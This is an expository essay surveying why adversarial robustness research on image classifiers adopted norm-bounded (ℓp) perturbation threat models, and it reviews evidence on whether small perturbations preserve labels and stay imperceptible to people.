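# Why adversarial robustness research adopted norm-bounded perturbations as its standard threat model

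## What the norm-bounded threat model says and how it became the default

Adversarial robustness research studies how machine learning models behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. Most of these models are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled data to sort inputs into fixed classes, such as the kinds of object in a photograph. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example broadly, as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They observe that many papers use the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model had classified correctly. The narrow usage goes back to a 2013 finding that changes too slight for people to notice could make leading image classifiers give wrong answers.

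Work on attacks and defenses needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), think even researchers with no interest in security need one, because without it a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Most research since 2013 has used the norm-bounded threat model, in which the attacker starts from an ordinary input and may move it no further than a fixed distance.

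### Why the attack needs an original input

If an attacker could submit any input, he could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would correctly change its output to "dog". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this swap "not an interesting attack" and give it as the reason researchers set a norm-based limit on changes to each input.

The right output of a classifier depends on the input, so a changed output counts as an error only if the right answer has stayed the same. Normally a person would have to look at the altered image to judge this, but an automated search tries far too many images for that. If every altered image has to stay close to an original whose label is known, the researcher can reuse that label and have a program count the errors. Carlini and colleagues state the underlying assumption that small changes, under the chosen measure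 of distance, do not change the true class.

### Measuring a change

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change to the image is then another list, δ, which holds the amount added to each number. The ℓp norms measure the size of that list. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the general formula as

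$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the formula gives the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2, it gives the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the result approaches the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the coordinates that changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count, but the name is still used.

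An example image has four grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, up or down, and gets 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7. Another raises only the first pixel, by 0.4, and gets 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8.

| Measure | Every pixel shifted by 0.1 | One pixel raised by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 4 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two changes are the same size under ℓ1, but the concentrated one is four times larger under ℓ∞ and four times smaller under ℓ0. A limit of 0.1 in ℓ∞ therefore permits faint changes across the whole image but forbids the single bright pixel, while a limit of one in ℓ0 does the reverse. The difference is visible in real images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as a kind of faint blurring, and attacks under ℓ1 as salt-and-pepper noise on a few pixels.

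The norm ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, and ε is the attacker's budget. For an image of two pixels the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ1 ball a diamond. (Researchers usually add the condition that pixel values stay in their valid range.) A model f is locally robust at x if its prediction is constant over the ball, that is, if for every x′

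$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still uses this definition, with the ℓ∞ norm.

Local robustness cannot hold everywhere. As *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out, some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two predictions, unless the model is degenerate. A model that outputs "cat" for every image whatsoever is degenerate in this sense, and it is locally robust at every point for every ε. Constancy is therefore worth little by itself, and researchers who compare models usually report robust accuracy, which brings in the correct labels. For n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ it is

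$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

or in words, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every allowed change to a real image. In practice researchers run the best attacks they know and count the inputs that survive, so the published figure is an upper bound: a better attack can lower it.

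### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

The 2013 finding came with a different question attached. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed no budget. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l in advance, and looked for the closest image to which the network would give that label:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

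Here r is the change to the image and m is the number of pixel values. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they instead minimized a weighted sum, c·|r| plus a loss that falls as the network's score for the wrong label l rises. The constant c sets the weight on |r|, and they searched over c for the closest image that the network still labelled l.

They reported their results as distances. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they gave the average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 length divided by 28. The figure was 0.058 for a small network with two hidden layers that misread 1.64% of ordinary test digits. It was 0.14, the largest in the comparison, for a linear classifier whose training had kept its weights very small,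 but that classifier also had the highest error rate, misreading 20% of ordinary test digits. These distances rank the models but don't establish whether 0.058 is a failure or 0.14 a success.

Biggio and Roli recount that Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret what deep networks learn, and expected that any change big enough to flip a prediction would visibly alter the object or its background. The smallest change that flips a prediction is the natural thing to measure when studying a network's sensitivity.

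In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) first chose a limit ε in the ℓ∞ norm, then measured how much error perturbations within that limit could cause. They motivated the limit with an argument about sensor precision, and the choice of norm suited their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, where m here is the average absolute value of the weights. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the output changes by 196 times that average, though no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. If m stays the same, adding pixels increases the change in output while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation remains ε.

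Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this step to neural networks. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, all in a single step. Carlini and Wagner stress that Goodfellow's group designed the method to be fast, not to find the smallest change. The group therefore reported error rates at a stated ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%. When the group trained a network of the stronger kind on altered digits as well as the originals, its error rate at the same ε fell to 17.9%.

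Security researchers studying spam and malware had already placed limits on attackers. These limits represented the attacker's costs or the need for an altered message or file to keep its function. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) limited attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files to a maximum distance, which they interpreted as the attacker's effort or cost. They also noted that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from such a file.

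In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the perturbation budget part of the definition of security. They objected that earlier defenses came without a clear account of which attacks they ruled out. They proposed first specifying a set S of allowed changes, which "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", and calling a model robust when no change in S makes it err. Training then becomes a min-max problem, a version of which two 2015 papers had already considered. For S they used the ℓ∞ ball, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept an accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. They called richer notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later work.

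### Why a budget gives a verdict

A fixed budget can rank models differently than average distance does. In a made-up example, two models classify the same five images correctly. For model A, the smallest changes that cause an error have sizes 0.02, 0.02, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of about 0.31. For model B, all five are 0.25. A looks better by average distance. But if an attacker is limited to changes of size ε = 0.2, a model passes on an image only when the smallest change that causes an error is larger than ε, so A passes on three images and B on all five.

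With ε = 0.3, however, B fails on every image and A still passes on three. The result depends on the budget as well as the model, and someone has to choose the budget. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts this as a shortcoming of local robustness, because the required radius should vary from input to input. An input deep inside its class should withstand large changes, while even a tiny radius may be acceptable for one near the border between two classes. The paper also shows that the two formulations are closely related mathematically. Given a program that can decide whether a network is locally robust at a given radius, a binary search finds the largest radius at which it is. The individual distances are enough to calculate robust accuracy for every ε, but their average is not.

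The two kinds of claim also fail differently. If a researcher reports an average minimum distance of 0.25 and someone with a better search finds closer errors, the figure might drop to 0.2, but it is hard to say that the model has failed at anything. In contrast, a single counterexample disproves the claim that no change within 0.25 alters the prediction on a certain image. Biggio and Roli argue that a budget supports a guarantee of the form "if the noise stays within ε, performance drops by no more than δ", whereas minimal changes support only a guarantee against an average level of noise. They would have preferred to see performance plotted against a growing budget.

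Biggio and colleagues observed that a defender can easily stop an input that barely crosses the decision boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. A sensible attacker would therefore use the rest of the allowed perturbation to cause a confident error.

Researchers kept using minimum distance. Carlini and Wagner built their 2016 attacks to find close adversarial examples and compared them by total distortion, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues still listed both measures as common definitions of robustness. The main change by then was in the form of the claims people made for defenses.

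### The standard rules

By 2018 the convention was firm enough for Gilmer and colleagues to reconstruct it from the literature, though many of the papers never stated it. From evaluation protocols and informal descriptions they inferred a common set of rules that fits well over fifty papers:

- The attacker receives a starting point drawn from the data distribution, in practice an image from the test set, and does not get to choose it.
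- The attacker may add any change whose ℓp norm is at most ε.
- The attacker wins by causing an error, either any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

They also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the defender moves first and has to anticipate every attack within the rules, since most papers seemed to assume this. The usual score was the error rate under the worst change to each image that the researchers' attack could find. The group points out that this score averages the worst-case results across images, so even an exact calculation would give no guarantee for any particular image.

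The rules don't specify what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues treat that as a separate part of the threat model and recommend assuming complete knowledge of the defense. The rules also don't specify the attacker's purpose, and Gilmer's group wrote their paper largely to ask which real attackers would follow them. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped write the papers of 2013 and 2014.

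The convention has lasted. In 2026, Rando and colleagues still cited a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the CIFAR-10 budget from 2017, as their example of a simple threat model. They described robustness to ℓp-bounded changes as a largely unsolved problem.

Researchers have defended the choice on six grounds. Small changes do not alter the correct label. People cannot see them. Attackers need to escape notice, so they will keep their changes small. The norm ball is simple enough to make attacks, training and proofs computable. A fixed budget lets different groups compare their defenses. And a model that fails inside a small ball will also fail against attackers with fewer constraints, so robustness there is a minimum requirement.

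## Small changes should not change the correct label

Scoring an altered photograph against the original's label is valid only if the alteration did not change the correct label. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect small alterations to preserve it, based on the limited precision of digital images.

### The argument from sensor precision

Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which gives 256 levels of brightness, so they record no detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond differently to an image x and an altered image x + η if every entry of η is smaller than that. Differences lost when the image is recorded carry no information about the scene. Because the precision limit applies to each pixel separately, the argument leads to the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel, and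 to a budget of 1/255 of the range.

The group limited the claim to problems with well-separated classes, and that limit is necessary. Someone can fade a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog in 255 equal steps, with no pixel value changing by more than 1/255 at any step. A classifier whose label never changed after a step of that size would give both photographs the same label. So the argument can hold around the images people want to classify, but not around every possible image.

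On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the group followed this argument and used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the scale their network used. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, almost 64 times the precision of an 8-bit pixel, and gave a different justification in a footnote. MNIST pixels are essentially binary, roughly standing for ink or no ink, so they thought it was fair to expect a classifier to handle perturbations "within a range of width 0.5". They added that people can read the perturbed images without difficulty.

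If every pixel starts at 0 or 1, a budget of 0.25 can raise a pixel without ink to at most 0.25 and lower a pixel with ink to no less than 0.75. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 then recovers the original digit, as it does for every budget below 0.5. But a person may still see a different digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a one and a four that look dramatically different to people but become identical after rounding at 0.5. The four can be drawn with grey strokes just too faint to survive the rounding.

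The budgets that later became standard are also too large for the sensor argument to justify. Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is eight brightness levels, and 0.3 on MNIST, which is about 76 levels.

### Copying labels to nearby points

Researchers need labels for training as well as for scoring. Adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case altered inputs, produces new images at every step, and each needs a label before the model can learn from it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to active learning, where a model selects new inputs and a person labels them. In their version, a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the person.

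Researchers have avoided even more manual label checking since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 500 million samples and ran a ten-step attack on the images during training, which produced more altered images than people could have checked by eye.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, spell out what the shortcut assumes. On the broad definition, x* is an adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ O(x*), where f is the model and O gives the label that people would choose. The narrow definition replaces this with two conditions that a computer can check, f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is an original that the model classified correctly. For the two definitions to agree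 inside the ball whatever the model does, the true labelling must be constant on the ball around every original x:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; O(x') = O(x)$$

O can also return no class for an image that people cannot recognize as anything on the list, so a change can violate the condition by making the object unrecognizable as well as by turning it into something else. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different recognizable class. When ε exceeds ε*(x), the usual score can count a model as fooled for switching to the new class along with people, and as robust for ignoring the change.

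### Separation between the classes

The condition requires images with different labels to be at least 2ε apart (strictly more, if changes of exactly ε are allowed). Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog were less than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them would be within ε of both, so the condition would require it to be labeled both cat and dog. This minimum distance can be checked without asking anyone to look at altered images.

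Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances under the ℓ∞ norm in four image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each image, they searched the training set for the closest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance they found and the budget they listed as typical. The last column is half the smallest such distance between training images, which is the largest budget that passes the test. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

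| Dataset | Typical ε | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, one in test set | Largest ε that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of 73,257 images, because one picture appeared twice under different labels and another was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three such duplicate pairs and two very noisy images. With those exceptions, every typical budget passes comfortably. The MNIST budget in the table is smaller than the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, but 0.3 also passes, since doubling it gives 0.6, which is less than 0.737. A budget of 0.4 fails because doubling it gives 0.8.

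Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both robust and accurate if inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is the furthest an attacker can move an input. Several earlier papers had suggested that robustness must reduce accuracy. The proof constructs a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a cat by at most r, the result is within r of the original cat and at least r from every dog, since every dog was at least 2r from the original. The classifier therefore still labels it "cat", apart from possible ties at exactly r. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, build on this result in their defence of norm-bounded research, and call the assumption of separability "mild and realistic".

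Even when collected images with different labels are well separated, the correct label can still change within the ball around one of them. Suppose a classifier sorts rods into short and long, and the true boundary is at a length of 0.3. The dataset contains short rods between 0.1 and 0.2 and long rods between 0.8 and 0.9. The closest pair with different labels is 0.6 apart, so the separation test allows any budget below half that distance, or 0.3. But with a budget of 0.2, an attacker can stretch a short rod from 0.2 to 0.4, which makes it a long rod. The test does not detect this because the dataset has no rods between 0.2 and 0.8.

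Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their theorem covers everything the underlying distribution could produce, but they measured only actual data, so they infer only that close images with different labels are too rare to turn up in the test sets. An attacker can submit such rare images, as well as images that the process behind the dataset would never produce. MNIST digits, for example, are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large collection of them might not contain the images their own attack produced.

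They illustrate the problem with a small artificial task. Each input has a first feature, equal to +1/2 or −1/2, whose sign is the true class. In the curated dataset, a second feature, equal to +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign. A model that reads only the second feature is almost always right, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing the first feature by just over 1/2 can reverse the true class while the model's answer stays the same. Apart from the rare inputs whose two features disagree, the two classes are 2 apart, so the data would pass the separation test at a budget of 0.99, even though a change of about half that size can reverse the true class.

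### How large the ball can be

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is too large for the norm-bounded threat model to be useful on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every pixel is within 0.5 of the value 0.5, so an attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey rectangle. A model gives that rectangle one label, say "cat", and so misclassifies every image that isn't a cat under the worst allowed change. With ten equally common classes, no model can therefore have robust accuracy above 10%, which a model can achieve by labelling every image "cat".

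An attacker's ability to obscure a digit grows gradually as the budget ε approaches 0.5. On a binary image, the attacker can reduce the contrast between ink and background from 1 to 1 − 2ε, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.3 and 0.2 at ε = 0.4. He can also change only selected parts of the image. At ε = 0.4, he can draw new strokes at a brightness of 0.4 and dim unwanted ink to 0.6, so the added strokes are almost as strong as the ones he wants people to overlook. At ε = 0.1, new strokes reach only 0.1 and unwanted ink stays at 0.9 or above, so the original digit dominates.

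Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* justifies the ball more carefully, as only a subset of the changes that could not alter an image's content. Shifting a photograph of a cat by a few pixels can be an enormous change in any ℓp norm, but the photograph still shows a cat. Leaving such changes out of the ball does not make the labels wrong, whereas including a change that turns the cat into a dog does. The justification therefore always holds if ε is small enough, but a smaller ball also covers fewer of the changes that a classifier ought to withstand.

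Tramèr and colleagues show why no choice of ε removes this problem. They replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A ball of radius 19 around the original contains both altered images, so a model that assigns one label throughout the ball must label the pineapple a goldfinch. A smaller ball excludes both images, so the model's label may change under the harmless noise. The same conflict arises wherever some change that preserves the class is larger than the smallest change that alters it. This is bound to happen in photographs of small objects, because covering the object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

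Finding a better distance than an ℓp norm is hard. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, from any image, every image of the same class is closer than every image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify perfectly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier would provide an aligned distance, equal to 0 between two images of the same class and 1 otherwise. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem. Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody can formalize semantic similarity, but they list this among the reasons for studying ℓp robustness.

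### Altered digits that people read differently

Jacobsen and colleagues tested label preservation by looking for images inside the ball that people would assign to a different class. If a model's prediction stays the same on such an image, they call it an invariance-based adversarial example. It exploits the model's failure to respond to a meaningful change, unlike an ordinary attack, which exploits sensitivity to changes the model should ignore. The same five researchers extended the tests in the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues.

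They worked on MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become strongly robust within sizeable norm balls. To alter an 8, their program took all the training digits that were not 8s and slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized each one, in ways that should not change its class. It then picked the candidate closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it blended the 8 towards the 3 as far as the budget allowed. Under ℓ0, it found the pixels where the two images differed by more than half the range, grouped them into clusters, and applied only some of the clusters, using a generative model to score how plausible the results looked. The successful ℓ0 attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

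Tramèr and colleagues also had one author edit 50 test digits by hand in a program that enforced the budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who judged an image agreed on a label other than the original. People agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Images | Share whose label changed for people |
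|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Two of the automatic figures may be slightly high. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3, though its table already has 55% and 21%. Both papers report 34 ℓ0 images on which people kept the original label and 18 without a consensus, which brings the total to 100 with 48 successes but 107 with 55. The higher figures may count images where the most popular answer had changed but fell short of 70%, which is the rule both papers used when they later tested models.

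The percentages are lower bounds on how often label preservation breaks. A successful image proves that the ball around a digit contains a change of class, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because the search may have missed it. The rate rose from 37% to 88% when a person made the edits instead of the program, which suggests that the automatic bound is loose. At ε = 0.3, however, the hand edits did little better than the program.

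The results also confirm that separation alone does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. A budget of 0.3 easily passes the separation test on MNIST, yet people read about a quarter of the hand-edited digits as different digits from the originals.

Tramèr and colleagues compared models' labels with people's on the digits whose class had changed. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched the new human label on 33% of the images, and a network adversarially trained at the same budget matched it on none. Binary-ABS, a model that rounds its inputs, had a robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.4 by the usual measure, but it matched the human label on only 8% of the digits that had changed class within that budget. Across a series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, the match with human labels fell as the training budget rose. Even a network trained at 0.2, below both attack budgets,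 matched human labels less often than an undefended one.

The comparison with undefended models is less certain than the human results. It rests on few images (21 at ε = 0.3, if the higher count is right), so 33% is about seven digits. It also depends on which undefended model is used. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, like most of the robust networks, and on 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly fewer than two of the robust networks did. In the 2020 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 80% of ℓ0 images.

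In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a model with certified robustness, a proof that no change within the norm ball alters its prediction. The proof covered 87% of MNIST test digits at ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested the model on 100 images they had altered automatically within that budget. It gave the original label to 96% of them but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with the human labels on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, even when the change leads people to label the digit differently.

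Varying the training images helped a little. In the 2020 paper, the group trained models against an attacker that could rotate and shift each digit before adding ℓ∞ noise, which made it harder for the models to rely on the digits being centred. These models agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended model when the perturbation budget was large.

### Attacked photographs at the standard budget

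MNIST is unusual for its nearly binary pixels and large budgets. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54/255 apart, so a budget of 25/255 still passes the separation test. Some researchers had nevertheless tried to train CIFAR-10 models to withstand changes of 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues also cite an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is itself an ImageNet class.

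Those budgets are two to four times the usual one. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their model kept 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, so the attack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team assigned each of these altered images to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also classified the altered images.

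Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, and it fell by at least 21% for each of the three people. To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, the group assumed that people would have classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, since the model had. That gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%, which implies that the three people were right on about 64% of the images they saw. The 90.46% estimate is close to the limit of about 90% that the group had predicted for models with unlimited computing power.

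The attack explains only part of the missing 9.5 points. If accuracy was 25% higher on the unaltered versions, people misread 11% to 15% of these images before anyone changed them, depending on whether the 25% means percentage points or a proportion. That would account for roughly 300 to 400 of the 954 errors they made on average. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some of those that defeat a strong classifier are unclear to begin with.

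The group also counted how many altered images had stopped showing their labelled class. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, about 280, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the attacked model. The group describes these images as clearly showing the wrong class, for example a horse that looked like another animal after the change. The remaining invalid images no longer showed any object clearly.

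The group acknowledges that three labellers from its own research team are a small sample. Some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack, which would make the count too high as a measure of the attack's effect. The count may also miss class changes, because AutoAttack searched for the model's mistakes rather than for images that people would misread. An attack aimed at people might well find class changes around some of the 7,371 images that nobody looked at, as editing by hand did on MNIST.

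The attacked model also affects whether the original label still fits an altered image. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that altered images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Images made by attacking ordinary networks fooled people only when viewing time was limited. The ball around a photograph contains the same images for every model, but an attack on a fragile network can stop at a meaningless pattern of noise. An attack on a network that is robust to such noise has to change something that matters to the class. Labels copied from the original images therefore become less reliable as models grow more robust, even if the perturbation budget stays the same.

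### Which budgets keep the label

For changes below 1/255, the sensor argument holds for ordinary photographs, and the human studies don't contradict it. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the premise that small changes preserve the correct label is usually but not always true. The attack left the labels of more than nine in ten images valid, and the separation between classes did not predict the exceptions. By 25/255, the changes reliably fool people, so researchers can no longer assume that a perturbed CIFAR-10 image keeps its original label.

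On MNIST, the premise fails for at least a quarter of digits at 0.3, if the hand-edited sample is typical, and for most digits at 0.4. It probably holds at 0.1, where any stroke an attacker adds is very faint beside the original ink, though this is inferred from the contrast, not tested on human readers. The 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used is uncomfortably close to 0.3. People could read the digits their attack produced, but deliberately trying to redraw a digit within that budget is a harder test of the premise.

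Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into one another than others, and concluded that it may be difficult to set one radius for the whole dataset. A radius small enough to preserve the correct label of the most ambiguous image would be needlessly small for most of the others.

How much wrong labels matter depends on what a researcher uses the accuracy figure for. When Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, wrong labels on a few percent of the images could not have changed the conclusion that the network was far from robust. By 2024, the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues failed on only 2,629 images, and the four labellers could not reliably assign 28% of those to the original class either.

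## Small norm as a stand-in for what people cannot see

The second reason for using the norm ball is that people supposedly cannot see the allowed changes, because the norm measures how different two images look. This is a stronger claim than label preservation, since a change can be obvious without affecting the correct label. If someone draws a moustache on a photograph of a cat, everybody sees it and still says "cat". If the stronger claim were true, label preservation would follow for any clear photograph, because people give the same answer to two pictures they can't tell apart.

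Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work suggesting that ℓp norms are "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance", but they acknowledged in the same paper that no metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it. They declined to say which metric was best and left the search for a good one to later research. They still used ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because most existing work had used one of the three, and the designers of the defense they wanted to break had claimed security under two of them.

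Mądry and colleagues wanted their set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They offered the ℓ∞ ball, which others had recently studied, as a natural but not final version of this set.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Another 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

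### Invisible changes with large norms

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the claim into two parts, either of which can fail without the other. A small norm is necessary for similarity if every pair of images that look alike is also close in the norm, and sufficient if every pair that is close in the norm also looks alike.

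The first half fails on very simple images. A 32×32 greyscale image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black (0) and white (1), looks the same to a viewer after it is shifted sideways by one pixel. But the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the original and shifted images are 1 apart in ℓ∞ and √1024 = 32 apart in ℓ2, the largest distances possible. A blank grey image of the same size, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 0.5 away from the stripes in ℓ∞ and 16 away in ℓ2. Both norms therefore place the stripes closer to the blank image than to their shifted copy.

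Even brightening gives a less extreme case. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. If each one rises by 8/255, about 3% of the range, the ℓ2 distance is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

This is more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which would allow a rise of only 2.3 brightness levels. Yet the same slight brightening, which is hard to notice without flipping between the two versions, just fits inside the usual ℓ∞ ball of 8/255.

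Sharif and colleagues give figures for real photographs of this size. Slight rotations and shifts made one network misclassify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The altered pictures still look much like the originals, but they are at least 15.83 away in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, attributes the mismatch to ℓp norms weighting every pixel equally, although people care more about some pixels, such as those that form edges.

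An attacker can make invisible changes that lie far outside any ordinary norm ball, and a model's robust accuracy does not measure how the model handles them. That alone would not stop a researcher from using the ball as a sample of invisible changes, which requires only that the changes inside the ball be invisible.

### Visible changes with small norms

Sharif and colleagues tested whether closeness in the norm is sufficient for two images to look alike to people by searching for counterexamples. They thought asking people directly about similarity would be too vague, because two pictures can be alike in many ways. Instead, they showed originals and altered versions to separate groups and asked each person to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. If the groups disagreed about what an image showed, the two versions could not look alike.

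Sharif and colleagues ran one study for each norm, with 201, 99 and 99 participants. (These add up to 399, though their published abstract gives 299.) In each study, one group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. The networks were the robust ones that Mądry's group had released.

For ℓ0, an automatic attack changed 4.9% of a digit's pixels on average, and a team member who edited digits by hand changed 4.5%. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the researchers guided their attacks with SSIM, a measure of image similarity that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. Keeping the norm at the same limit, they raised SSIM to make an altered image look like the original and lowered it to make the image look different.

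| Norm and images | Size of change | Human accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

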